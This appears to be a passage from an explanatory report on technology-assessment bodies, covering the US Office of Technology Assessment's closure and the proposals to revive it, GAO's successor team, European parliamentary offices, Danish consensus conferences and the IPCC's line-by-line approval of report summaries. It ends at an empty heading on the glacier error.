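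The study was salient because it answered the question on which the utilities' argument depended, and it arrived before the vote. Its effect on the outcome is harder to judge, because Blair helped to produce the study and pressure for competition had been building since the late 1970s. OTA also answered a narrower question than whether deregulation would benefit consumers. In California, power companies exploited a badly designed market in 2000 and 2001, causing blackouts and very high prices even though the system was technically able to cope with competition.

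OTA continued to help Congress after delivering a report. It followed the electricity study with work on whether the electromagnetic fields around new power lines were harmful. When Congress was revising the Clean Air Act in the late 1980s, committee members from both parties could ask OTA's analysts how a proposed clause would affect a particular state. Senator Ted Stevens called the analysts "shared staff". OTA had already given the committee its report by then, so analysts who knew the subject could answer.

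### Stakeholders and the wider public

Critics said that OTA had too few channels for public input. One former staff member called this "outrageous" and said the process was highly participatory. The two sides partly had different publics in mind. Fred Wood, another former staff member, described participation by organised stakeholder groups as a founding principle of OTA's method, but conceded that it took time and was not always balanced. Sclove complained that OTA never developed a way to draw out the informed views of lay people.

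Stakeholder panels are useful because they expose weak arguments to people with a reason to attack them, but they leave out anyone without a representative. Staff at the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) chose which representatives to invite to its panels. A utility, an environmental group or a trade union could send someone, but a household that would pay the electricity bill and belonged to no organisation could not.

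European offices later took more interest in lay people. *Taking Stock of TA in Europe and Abroad* (Hennen and Nierling, 2015) says that Europe's parliamentary offices drew on OTA's example but differed from it in organisation, methods and mission, at a time when technology assessment was putting more weight on involving stakeholders and the wider public. The best-known example is the Danish Board of Technology, which let lay panels question experts.

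### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won the House in 1994 on a platform that included cutting Congress's staff. The following year, they proposed ending OTA's funding of about $22 million a year. The House voted to save part of the office by moving its functions to the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions from existing research. Under this plan, OTA would have lost 50 of its 190 jobs and about a third of its budget. The Librarian of Congress, who oversees the research service, fought the plan, and a Senate committee objected that the merger would harm the service. The final law dropped the merger and closed OTA.

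Ron Packard, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of the budget, justified closing OTA by saying that it had done a good job but that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, could do the same work. Neither office took over the work. The auditor, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published its first technology assessment in 2002, and Sadowski and Guston's *Technology Assessment in the USA* counts only seven by the middle of the 2010s. This suggests that OTA's work was not a duplicate, but also that most members of Congress did not miss it enough to pay for a replacement.

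The complaint that OTA was slow was better founded. A full assessment took 18 months on average, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, said that reports too often came well after the decision. OTA also gave briefings and wrote shorter papers, which reduced the problem but did not solve it. But slowness does not explain why Congress singled out OTA. Blair, who later spent 20 years at the National Academies, says the Academies were perhaps even slower, and Congress at first commissioned more studies from them after OTA closed.

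The accusation of bias centred on missile defence. In 1984, Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, wrote a paper for OTA on President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. He concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to serve as a basis for policy. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. Gibbons had three outside experts review it, and OTA refused to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said that the reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence and accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan. OTA published two more critical reports, in 1985 and 1988.

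The timing suggests that the missile defence reports don't fully explain OTA's closure. OTA's budget kept growing after the reports and peaked in 1992, adjusted for inflation. Republicans had a Senate majority when the first two reports came out and did not close the office then. But they did not control both chambers until 1995, and some still held the reports against OTA. In *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA, says that its prominent work on missile defence was part of the reason it got into trouble.

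Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, give most weight to symbolism. The new Republican leaders wanted to cut the executive branch and thought they would have more moral authority if they first abolished one of Congress's own agencies. The best evidence for this is testimony from a Heritage Foundation representative in April 1995, who said that OTA did "good work and useful work" but should close anyway. OTA accounted for about 1% of the legislative branch's budget. GAO lost almost 900 people, a fifth of its staff, between 1994 and 1996. That was several times OTA's workforce, but closing OTA let the leadership say that it had eliminated a whole agency.

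The leadership wanted to close something for symbolic reasons, and it was able to close OTA because the office had a narrow constituency. The people who knew OTA best were committee chairs and their staff. In 1995 the chairs changed, the committees were losing a third of their staff, and many newly elected members did not know what OTA was. The House did not appoint its half of the board that year. OTA was also weak internally. Reppert's *Internal Problems Confront OTA In Wake Of John Gibbons's Move* had described a difficult period of reorganisation and budget cuts after Gibbons left to become the White House science adviser.

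OTA's work was salient to the few dozen people who could commission it and to few others. Graves and Schuman report that OTA received many more requests than it could handle, and its electricity and clean air studies bore directly on bills. The Federation of American Scientists therefore goes too far when it concludes that OTA earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience, and that it closed for lack of demand. But OTA had no equivalent of the county agent, whom a farmer may know by name without ever having met a member of Congress. The support of a few prominent Republicans, including Stevens and Charles Grassley, could not make up for that.

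### The auditor takes over

Congress never repealed the 1972 law. OTA still exists on paper, and Congress could reopen it by giving it money.

In practice, the work passed to GAO. It began with a pilot study on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border, and consulted 35 outside experts for it. In 2019, GAO set up a science and technology assessment team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. GAO told Duffany in September 2025 that it had published close to 40 assessments since 2019. It also writes two-page explainers, including one on AI agents.

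GAO's team has fixed some of OTA's problems with speed and reach, but it lacks OTA's cross-party board. Blair says GAO has not reproduced other strengths of OTA's assessments either, such as peer review and access to outside advisers. The team also has no law of its own, and Congress has mostly directed its work through reports that accompany spending bills.

Because the team is part of a large agency, closing it would be less symbolic than closing OTA was, but its place in GAO has exposed it to a dispute unrelated to technology. GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws, and the White House replies that GAO has no authority over it. A 2025 House bill would have cut GAO's budget by 49%. Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, warned that the cut would mean 63% fewer staff and less investment in science and technology. Congress kept the budget roughly level.

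The dispute over GAO's budget resumed in 2026. Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, reports that a House committee proposed a 25% cut in May, while a Senate Republican draft in November proposed an increase of almost 6%, to $860 million. Congress has until 11 December to pass a budget or extend the current one. GAO has had no permanent head since Dodaro retired in 2025.

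### Proposals to revive the office

Members of Congress have tried to bring OTA back for most of the time since it closed. The House approved $6 million for it in its version of the 2020 budget, but the final law left the money out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount. The number of co-sponsors for a separate bill to modernise the office had fallen from 51 in the Congress that began in 2019 to 11 in the one that began in 2023.

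AI has renewed interest in the idea. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) describes a bill that five House members introduced on 29 October to create a Congressional Office of Technology. One of them, Jay Obernolte, is a Republican who also works on AI legislation. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service. These requirements address the old complaints about slowness and duplication. The sponsors present the office as a source of unbiased expertise on AI and other new technologies (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). They will have to start again if the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

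The bill specifies no funding. The last request was for $6 million. OTA's final budget was about $45 million in today's money, and Graves told Transformer that an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million. By comparison, Meta and Google together spent $42.5 million on lobbying in 2025. An office with $6 million could answer some questions quickly but could not do many studies on the scale of the electricity report.

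The bill envisages scientists and engineers joining the office for up to a year, on leave from universities, research groups or industry. Many of the people who understand frontier AI best work for developers, so a small office that borrowed them could end up relying on the companies it was assessing. Temporary staff also made up about 40% of OTA's researchers, but permanent colleagues, an advisory panel and outside reviewers checked their work.

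A more modest proposal, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's draft *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), would write GAO's existing team into law for ten years and give it $13.4 million a year. The team would have to tell every member at the start of each Congress which topics it could analyse for them, which is an attempt to widen its constituency. The commission has also drafted the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), which would create a separate office for a congressional science and technology adviser.

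A separate office is easy to abolish, and a team inside GAO would face opposition from GAO's opponents. Writing the team into law would help a little, but Congress closed OTA by ending its funding, without repealing the law that created it.

### Four European offices

European parliaments began to copy OTA in the 1980s. *Cross-European Technology Assessment* records that six offices, including the British, German and Dutch ones, founded the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA) in 1990. EPTA's *Organisational rules* list three types of member: a permanent committee of parliament, a unit in the parliament's administration, or an independent institution with a mandate to advise parliament. France has a committee. The four offices below include the other two types, and Germany has a mixture, in which an outside research institute runs an office that belongs to parliament.

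| Office | Who owns or houses it | Who pays | Who chooses the topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), 1989 | Parliament | Both houses of Parliament | A board of members of both houses, outside scientists and officials |
| Germany: Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag (TAB), 1990 | The Bundestag, but a research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract | The Bundestag | The Bundestag's research committee, usually by agreement between the parties |
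| Netherlands: Rathenau Institute, 1986 | The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences | The education and science ministry | The institute's own board, after consulting parliament and others |
| Switzerland: TA-SWISS, 1992 | A foundation linked to the Swiss academies of science | The federal government, through the academies | A steering committee of outside experts |

The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) reached ordinary members from the start. Its main product is a four-page briefing for all members of both houses, rather than a book-length study for one committee. Charitable donations funded it at first because the government would not. Parliament took over the funding in 1993 and made the office permanent in 2001, after members had had several years to judge whether it was useful. The office has survived changes of governing party in 1997, 2010 and 2024.

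In Germany, the opposition helps choose the office's topics, so a party that loses an election still has a say in its work. TAB has kept operating through changes of chancellor in 1998, 2005, 2021 and 2025. The contract with the Karlsruhe institute runs for several years at a time, and the institute has plenty of other work, so its researchers' careers do not depend on the Bundestag alone.

The Dutch institute is further from parliament, can study a subject no party has raised, and has a mandate to stimulate public debate. It has survived many coalitions, although a ministry that pays for an institute can put pressure on it when its reports are inconvenient. Switzerland is a weak test of durability, because much the same parties have shared power there since 1959.

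Other European offices have closed. The Flemish parliament abolished its technology assessment institute at the end of 2012, and the Danish Board of Technology, which a ministry funded, lost its state grant at about the same time. Neither a European design nor parliamentary or ministerial funding guarantees survival. The British and German offices suggest that it helps to have users in every party, including those out of power, and users beyond the committee chairs. OTA had users across parties but not beyond the committee chairs. With so few cases, this explanation is plausible but unproven.

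### What the offices have done on AI

ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and by April 2023 the German office, TAB, had published a study of it at the request of the Bundestag's research committee. Transformer calls Germany one of the first countries to release a parliamentary study of generative AI and attributes this to the country keeping its office. The study's timing shows that an established office can give a committee a first overview in much less time than OTA's 18-month average.

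POST published an explainer on AI in late 2023 and a briefing on its policy implications in early 2024. In December 2023, the Rathenau Institute, which advises the Dutch parliament, produced a report on generative AI that the interior ministry had commissioned. TA-SWISS studied automated decision-making in 2020 and deepfakes in 2024.

The hardest problem for all of these offices is getting access to information. GAO's April 2025 assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment found that companies generally did not report how much energy and water their models used, which left GAO without reliable estimates. OTA could call a committee chair when a government agency withheld cost data. The European offices have no power to make a developer hand over its test results, and most major developers are based outside their countries.

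## Consensus conferences, in which lay panels question experts

In a consensus conference, about 15 lay people study a disputed technology, question experts about it in public, and write a report with their own recommendations. The Danish Board of Technology held the first one in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. The Board was Denmark's technology assessment office, and parliament had also told it to support public debate. Its conferences gave a voice to people who belonged to no organised group and so were left out of the US Office of Technology Assessment's stakeholder panels.

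The consensus conference came from medicine. In 1977, the US National Institutes of Health began to hold conferences at which a panel of experts tried to agree on a disputed treatment or test. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, traces the Danish model to these meetings. The Danes put lay people on the panel and had experts answer their questions. Klüver (2025), who directed the Danish Board of Technology for many years, believes in *The Consensus Conference* that the Danish version was the first method by which citizens directly advised a parliament. The Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference*, a copy of the Board's description, lists 22 Danish conferences up to 2002, on subjects from food irradiation to road pricing.

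### How a conference works

*Reinventing Technology Assessment* (Sclove, 2010) gives the fullest short account of the method. It differs from the Board's description only in small details, such as whether the final event lasts three days or four.

1. **Topic.** The Board chooses a subject that parliament will soon deal with and that involves disputes about both facts and values. The toxicity of one chemical would be too narrow, and a national environmental strategy too broad. A steering committee oversees the project. It might include an academic scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist and someone from a public interest group.
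2. **Lay panel.** The Board advertises in newspapers or writes to one or two thousand randomly chosen adults. Between 100 and 200 people typically reply with a page about themselves and their reasons for applying. The Board picks about 15 of mixed age, sex, education, occupation and region, and avoids anyone who already knows the subject well or has a stake in it.
3. **First weekend.** The panel meets a neutral facilitator, discusses a background paper and starts to draft questions.
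4. **Experts.** The Board assembles 12 to 15 people who can answer the questions, including representatives of interest groups.
5. **Second weekend.** The panel reads more and revises its questions. The experts then prepare answers in plain language.
6. **Public hearing.** The event takes place in the parliament building. On the first day, each expert speaks for 20 to 30 minutes. On the second, the panel cross-examines them all, and the audience can ask questions too.
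7. **Report.** The experts leave, and the panel writes 15 to 30 pages. It tries to agree on every point and records any disagreements that remain.
8. **Delivery.** On the last day, the experts may correct factual errors but not opinions. The panel presents its report to the press, and the Board sends it to members of parliament.

In the cross-examination, experts must answer each other as well as the panel. The organisers of the first US conference dropped this step because they could not afford to keep all their experts there for a second day. Sclove, in *Telecommunications and the future of democracy*, regretted the loss, because lay people learn more when they can use one expert's testimony to challenge another's.

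The panels' reports have rarely been simply for or against a technology. In 1992, a Danish panel on genetically engineered animals worried that patents would encourage people to treat animals as objects, and that altered animals might displace wild species. But it saw little ecological risk in keeping engineered cows in fenced fields.

### Who controls each step

Critics object that organisers can easily steer a lay panel. The panel depends on the organisers for almost everything it knows about the subject, and they make several decisions before it first meets.

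| Step | Who decides | How an organiser could steer it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The Board | Ask how to introduce a technology, so that nobody asks whether to |
| Lay panel | The Board, from volunteers | Favour applicants whose letters suggest a convenient view |
| Background paper | A writer the Board hires, with the steering committee's approval | Present one side's assumptions as settled |
| Questions | The lay panel, with a facilitator | Hurry past awkward questions |
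| Experts | The lay panel, mostly from a list the steering committee draws up | Leave out the best critics |
| Hearing | The Board sets the timetable, and the panel asks the questions | Leave no time for experts to challenge each other |
| Report | The lay panel, with secretarial help | Allow too little time for drafting |
| Delivery | The Board | Publish when no decision is pending |

The planning committee can limit a panel's choice of experts. Involve's *Consensus conference*, a guide from a British participation charity, says that the citizens select the witnesses. But *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007) found that Danish panels chose from names the planning committee suggested. A panel new to a subject is unlikely to notice who is missing from the list.

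Blok studied a 2003 conference on environmental economics, which puts money values on environmental benefits so that officials can compare them with costs. The subject was already political because Denmark's government had recently set up an institute that relied on such comparisons, under Bjørn Lomborg, a prominent critic of environmentalists. The panel's information material opened with the assumption that environmental economics would become more influential. Blok thinks this made outright rejection look naive and helps explain why the panel accepted the method with conditions. Nine of the 19 experts were economists, but none identified with ecological economics, a school that is more sceptical of treating nature as capital.

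The economists still fared badly, for example in a dispute over the discount rate, the percentage by which analysts reduce a benefit's value for each year of waiting. An environmental sociologist proposed setting it at zero, which would have undermined the economists' calculations. The economists had to defend their own rates, and the panel saw that they disagreed with each other. The panel's report mentioned that disagreement and repeated parts of the sociologist's argument almost word for word. Disagreement among experts therefore gives a panel some protection against an organiser's assumptions, but a skilled speaker can also have more influence than the evidence justifies. Blok could not observe how the panel weighed the testimony, because the panel deliberated in private and left no records.

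The wording of the topic is harder for a panel to correct. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares two conferences held in 1998, a Swiss one on electricity and society and a French one on genetically modified food. It concludes that how democratic a conference is depends heavily on the organisers' initial framing of the issue. A mixed steering committee can help because its members have opposing reasons to object to a biased question, but only if they represent the main sides of the dispute and can veto the wording.

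### What a panel of 16 can represent

A second objection is that 15 or so people cannot represent a country. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a randomly chosen panel of 16 has about a 44% chance (0.95^16) of including none of its members. More generally, the chance that a random panel of *n* people includes no one from a group with population share *p* is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Panel size | No member of a 5% group | At least two members of a 5% group | No member of a 1% group |
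|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 44% | 19% | 85% |
| 40 | 13% | 60% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 96% | 37% |

A country has many groups of this size, and a random panel of 16 would on average miss four or five of any ten. The third column matters because someone who is the only member of their group on a panel may feel pressure to speak for the whole group, or may say little.

Organisers can reduce this problem through stratified selection, choosing volunteers to meet targets for characteristics such as age, sex and region. The first US conference, held near Boston in 1997, shows how much this can change a panel. Guston (1998), in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel*, reports that African Americans made up 6.4% of the county's population. A random panel of 15 would have had a 37% chance of including none. The organisers found nine members through random phone calls, then put up posters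 and contacted community groups to find six more. The final panel had four African American members.

Targets work only for characteristics the organiser thinks of and can measure. A panel with the right mix of ages and regions may still contain too many people who enjoy new technology. Sixteen seats also cannot cover every combination of characteristics, such as older rural women without a degree. Stratification does not bring in people who never volunteer. If 2,000 people receive an invitation and 200 reply, the organiser is choosing from the 10% with the time, confidence and interest to take part. The Boston organisers admitted their selection probably favoured civic-minded people. They paid panel members $100 a day, and some members said the payment was important, and transport crucial, in enabling them to take part. Schweizer, Renn and Webler (2025), in *Conclusions and Outlook*, a review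 of participation methods, warn that random selection may miss the most alienated people unless organisers add outreach and support.

Small panels are also poor at measuring public opinion. If the public were evenly split on a question, a random panel of 16 would divide 11 to 5 or more unevenly about one time in five. A report that 11 of 16 members favour a ban is therefore weak evidence that most of the public does. *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End* (Scheufele, 2011) questions whether public meetings, including consensus conferences, are the right way to involve the public in science policy.

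Defenders reply that a panel is meant to work out what a varied group of people would recommend after studying a subject, whereas a poll measures what people think, usually before they have studied it. A panel can also raise a consideration that experts missed, and the argument for taking it seriously does not depend on how many people share it. Sclove adds that expert committees are also unrepresentative, since their members tend to be affluent and well connected, and often want more funding and less regulation for their own field. These are good reasons to use panels as a source of arguments and informed judgements, but they do not entitle a panel, or a politician citing its report, to say what the public wants.

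### What panel members learn

Guston's graduate students interviewed 37 people by telephone seven to nine months after the Boston conference. They reached 14 of the 15 panel members and nearly all of the experts and steering committee. The conference was about telecommunications and the future of democracy, and six of the panel members had never used a computer.

Nine of the 14 panel members said they had learned "a lot" or "some" about telecommunications, and 12 had a different or better understanding of the technological issues facing the country. All 14 said they would be very likely to take part again. Only four said they felt better able to influence public decisions, though one steering committee member had "no doubt" that the panel felt more empowered. Of the 20 organisers and experts interviewed, 11 said they had learned something about citizen participation, but only three had learned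 anything about telecommunications.

These figures are self-reported, and nobody tested people's knowledge before and after. Guston cites a more quantitative evaluation of a Dutch conference, which found that the audience learned as well as the panel.

There is less evidence on whether panel members changed their opinions. One person involved in the Boston conference compared the members' early questionnaires with their final report, and had the impression that they had shifted from individual concerns to the findings of the group. Guston's students interviewed the members only afterwards, so they could not measure how far anyone's views had changed. Many interviewees said the conference had confirmed what they already believed, mostly that citizens should take a larger part in such decisions.

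### When decision-makers listened

A panel can learn a great deal without influencing any decision. Uptake, a traceable change in a decision caused by public input, is the hardest result to demonstrate. The best-documented cases come from Denmark. According to the Board, its conferences led to a ban on the use of genetic tests in hiring and insurance. Sclove adds that parliament kept genetically modified animals out of its first biotechnology research programme and prohibited food irradiation except for dry spices.

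In each of these cases, parliament acted after a panel reported, but it might have done so anyway. Denmark had an active environmental movement and many politicians who were already cautious about biotechnology. Both sources had reasons to emphasise success, since the Board was describing its own work and Sclove campaigns for the method.

*Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998) is more systematic, combining a postal survey of Danish members of parliament with interviews and a poll of the public. Joss concludes that participation supports existing ways of making decisions but does not replace them. Sclove reports that the members Joss interviewed generally valued the conferences, and that several took the panels' reports down from their office shelves. This shows that the reports reached legislators, but it does not show how often they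 changed a vote.

The Board also tried to reach people who had not been on a panel. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, it subsidised more than 600 local debates on biotechnology. By 1995, about 35% of Danes were familiar with consensus conferences. A 1991 European Commission study found that more people in Denmark understood and supported their country's biotechnology policy than elsewhere in Europe. The debates may have contributed, but the comparison cannot separate their effect from that of other differences between Denmark and its neighbours.

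At least one company also paid attention. Sclove reports that the Danish biotechnology firm Novo Nordisk reconsidered its research strategy in the early 1990s after a panel criticised engineering animals to withstand industrial farming but supported genetic engineering to treat incurable diseases. Nobody could make the company respond, but the panel's report gave it an early indication of which products the public might reject, which was useful to a firm deciding where to invest.

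The Boston conference had no such effect. None of the people Guston's students interviewed could name a law, budget or regulation that it had changed. Congress had passed a major telecommunications act the year before, and the remaining decisions were too detailed for such a broad report. The organisers had briefed the panel on pending issues, but the panel was free to set its own agenda and chose other questions. Still, 12 of the 14 panel members interviewed thought such panels could help rebuild trust in government, though some thought so only if the government acted on the results.

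The conference also had few links to people in power. A coalition of universities, nonprofit organisations and a magazine ran it for about $64,000, and neither of the two federal participants was a decision-maker. A snowstorm kept a New York Times reporter away. By contrast, a British conference on plant biotechnology had 18 months of preparation and a full-time press officer, and led to 128 press reports. The Boston organisers saw their event mainly as a test of whether the method would work in the United States. Guston accepts that it succeeded in this, but says that holding more panels without working on their influence would be "a cruel hoax on the participants".

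The country where a consensus conference is held matters as much as how well it is run. John Dryzek and Aviezer Tucker compared conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States in *Deliberative Innovation to Different Effect* (2008). In Denmark, the panels were part of normal policy making. In France, officials used them to manage an issue, and in the United States, they served mainly as advocacy. An organiser who copies the Danish procedure elsewhere therefore cannot count on the legislature to listen as the Danish parliament does.

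Even in Denmark, the parliamentary group on environmental policy did not discuss the report from the 2003 conference on environmental economics. Blok suggests this was because the government had already committed itself to using environmental economics. The Board's project coordinator called the lack of interest disappointing and unusual, but the group did not have to discuss the report or explain why it had not.

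One remedy is to involve decision-makers earlier. Klüver found ways to bring them into the process so that they would feel some ownership of the result, according to newDemocracy's *Consensus Conferences with Lars Kluver* (2020). A politician who helps to choose the topic is more likely to read the report, but could also keep an awkward topic off the agenda.

### How the Board lost its mandate

Parliament set up the Board in 1986 and made it an independent body by law in 1995. On 15 November 2011, the government and five other parties agreed how to divide a reserve of research money for 2012, and ended the Board's grant as part of the deal. The agreement included every Danish party with seats in parliament. The minister listed the parties in the speech introducing the repeal bill (Folketinget, *Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet*).

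The research minister, Morten Østergaard, told parliament that the reason for the closure was the need to find money for the reserve. The Folketinget's *Nedlæggelse af Teknologirådet*, a message sent to the Board's representatives the day after the deal, describes the closure as part of an effort to find 300 million kroner. Closing the Board was supposed to save 10.4 million kroner a year (about €1.4 million), roughly 3.5% of the 300 million. In a reply to the Folketinget, the Board called this figure misleading. It had signed European Union contracts worth 13 million kroner in 2011 and won 70% of the EU grants it applied for.

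The heads of Europe's parliamentary technology assessment offices protested within three days in an open letter, which said that the Board had a leading role in the field (EPTA, 2011). The environmental group NOAH told the Danish parliament it was doubly ironic to close a body meant to involve citizens without involving anyone in the decision.

The Board's supporters abroad had no vote on the Danish budget, and its supporters at home were not organised. Each conference recruited a new panel, which dispersed after delivering its report. The 22 conferences up to 2002 had only about 300 panel members in total, too few to defend the Board as farmers had defended agricultural extension. Members of parliament appreciated the reports but could vote on biotechnology without them. Having users in every party seems to have helped the British and German offices, but every Danish party agreed to the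 cut that closed the Board, so a body needs users who value it enough to keep funding it.

The repeal act, *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (Lovtidende, 2012), abolished the Board in June 2012 and transferred its assets to the research ministry. A private foundation continued its work. Østergaard had insisted that any successor operate on ordinary market terms, without a fixed public grant. He also refused to give the foundation a special status, although he said parliament could make its own agreement with it.

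The foundation planned to rely on outside funding. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* records that it expected an annual turnover of about 9 million kroner and would start projects at the request of outside clients. The foundation also recognised that it would have to protect its independence from them. A client with a commercial or political interest in a technology now had a say in whether a conference took place.

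The Danish Board of Technology later agreed to merge with DeltagerDanmark, a group that works with municipalities on climate projects, to form an organisation with 65 employees, according to its *Merger of organisations*. EPTA's *Denmark* says the organisation took the name Democracy X in 2024. It organises citizen panels for the European Commission and still often works with Danish politicians, but it has not recovered its statutory role. It has been only an associate member of EPTA since 2017.

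## The IPCC and the joint approval of its reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research on climate change for governments. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988, and it has 195 member countries. It does no research of its own. Its three working groups, made up of hundreds of volunteer scientists, review published studies on the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to cut emissions (mitigation). The IPCC finished its sixth assessment in 2023. It is the usual point of comparison for newer bodies such as the UN's scientific panel on AI.

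The IPCC's member governments must agree on every line of a report's summary before the IPCC publishes it. This makes the report harder for them to ignore than a lay panel's report was for Denmark's parliament, which could leave it unread.

### From outline to final draft

Governments decide what a report will cover, and scientists decide who writes it. The IPCC's rules (2013) and its review fact sheet (2024) set out the steps:

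1. Experts and users of the reports, including officials, draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to have the report at all, and agree its scope, schedule and budget.
2. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected scientific leaders nominate possible authors.
3. The leaders of the working group choose from these names, and may add others. They have to aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and people who have done it before. At least one author, and normally two or more, should come from a developing country.
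4. The authors write a first draft, and experts normally have eight weeks to review it.
5. The authors revise it, and governments and experts review the second draft.
6. The authors prepare a final draft, and governments send written comments on the summary.
7. Governments meet to approve the summary and accept the full report.

In the IPCC, as in the Nebraska groundwater project, users choose the questions and scientists do the analysis. But in the IPCC, the users also go through the conclusions at the end.

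The IPCC's 2021 physical science report had 234 authors, who drew on more than 14,000 studies and received 78,007 comments on their drafts, about 333 per author. The authors must answer the comments in writing, and the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies once the report is final. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who cannot be among its authors, to oversee how the comments are handled.

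Authors also have to express uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary, in which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. A minister can repeat the phrase in a speech and a modeller can check it against data, so it works as a boundary object in Star and Griesemer's sense.

### Two kinds of veto

Most people who read anything from the IPCC read the summary for policymakers. The international relations scholar Hannah Hughes reports in *The Politics of Approval* that IPCC authors expect only reviewers, colleagues and students to read a whole chapter. Governments therefore concentrate on the summary. They "approve" it, agreeing to each line, but only "accept" the chapters, agreeing that the text as a whole is comprehensive, objective and balanced, according to the IPCC's fact sheet on approval (2024).

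In an approval session, delegates work through the draft sentence by sentence, and any government can object. The working group's two co-chairs, who are scientists, look for wording that everyone can accept. If they can't find it in the full meeting, they send the dispute to a smaller group, which reports back. The report's authors are in the room throughout. *IPCC AR6 made easy*, a guide from the German climate research centre GERICS, explains that they decide whether a proposed change is scientifically correct. They can veto text they consider inaccurate, according to Live Science's *how are IPCC reports written*.

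The draft discussed at a session in Madrid in 1995 said that humans were probably already affecting the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected, and delegates tried several words for how visible the effect was before they settled on a "discernible" human influence. The authors accepted the word because it fitted the evidence, though it was weaker than some had wanted. The sentence, which oil exporters had agreed to, became the best-known finding of the second assessment.

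Governments have a stronger veto than the authors, who can keep a false sentence out of the summary but cannot keep a true one in if a government refuses to accept it. Hughes notes that the authors' role limits how far delegates can change a sentence, but does not always stop them from making it vaguer or removing it. Readers can therefore trust what the summary includes more than how it was decided what to leave out.

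### The figures cut in Berlin

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the mitigation report. The draft contained figures that grouped countries into the World Bank's four income categories. The upper-middle-income group, which included China and Brazil, accounted for most of the recent growth in emissions, and by 2010 it emitted about as much as the high-income countries.

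The UN's climate treaty divides countries differently, listing those that were industrialised in 1992 and giving them heavier obligations than the rest. The Berlin meeting took place 20 months before the Paris conference, where governments would renegotiate who had to do what. Several developing countries objected that income groups implied a new division of responsibility, and that the figures drew attention away from rich countries' past emissions.

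Delegates could not agree on another way to group countries, so the figures were removed. The authors' veto did not prevent this, because nobody was asking them to print anything false. The published summary breaks down past emissions by gas and by economic sector, but has no figure showing them by country group. The data remained in the chapters and in a longer technical summary, which governments do not approve line by line.

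Some of the authors argued about it afterwards in the journal Science. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi said that policymakers had lost information they needed, and that the treaty's two groups of countries were out of date. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha replied that any way of grouping countries has political implications, because arranging the same data differently suggests a different answer about who should act. The delegates could only agree to leave the data out, but this second argument is a good reason to show them in several ways instead.

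The summary's section on international cooperation fared worse. The economist Robert Stavins, who coordinated the chapter behind it, complained in an open letter that governments had deleted almost three-quarters of the text. The remaining text was mostly headings without their explanations and examples. Stavins did not question the chapter itself, and urged people to read it instead of the summary.

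Governments fight over such passages because IPCC text is used in climate negotiations. Hughes describes a figure in the 2007 mitigation report showing how developed and developing countries might divide emissions cuts. The figure influenced the UN talks in Bali later that year, even though governments eventually rejected the approach. Delegates who have seen this happen have a reason to treat later figures as starting positions in a negotiation.

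### What governments can no longer disown

The alternative to joint approval was a panel of independent scientists, and international agencies had already set up a small advisory group of this kind on greenhouse gases in 1986. According to Shardul Agrawala's history of the IPCC's origins (1998), the US government pushed for an intergovernmental body instead, partly because its own agencies disagreed about climate policy and did not want to leave the assessment to scientists acting on their own. The advisory group soon faded away. The IPCC's reports have been part of the UN climate talks ever since.

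Approval commits a government in a limited way. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a special report on the effects of 1.5°C of global warming. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. The US delegation said that accepting the report had not meant endorsing its findings. Still, a government that has approved a text is in a weaker position to call the findings wrong, since its delegates had the chance to challenge every line.

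The reports' standing also helps others in climate talks. Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, says that IPCC authors took part in the first "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ended in 2023, and could push back when countries argued that they had done enough. Their figures had the backing of 195 governments, which an environmental group making the same points would have lacked.

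The process is slow. Governments began the sixth assessment in October 2015 and finished it in March 2023. That pace is tolerable for climate change, which develops over decades, but a report on frontier AI that took seven years would describe models nobody used any more. The approval sessions are also exhausting. Hughes quotes a British diplomat's account of one in 1990 that ended at four in the morning, a day late, with delegates shouting at each other from the podium.

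### The glacier error

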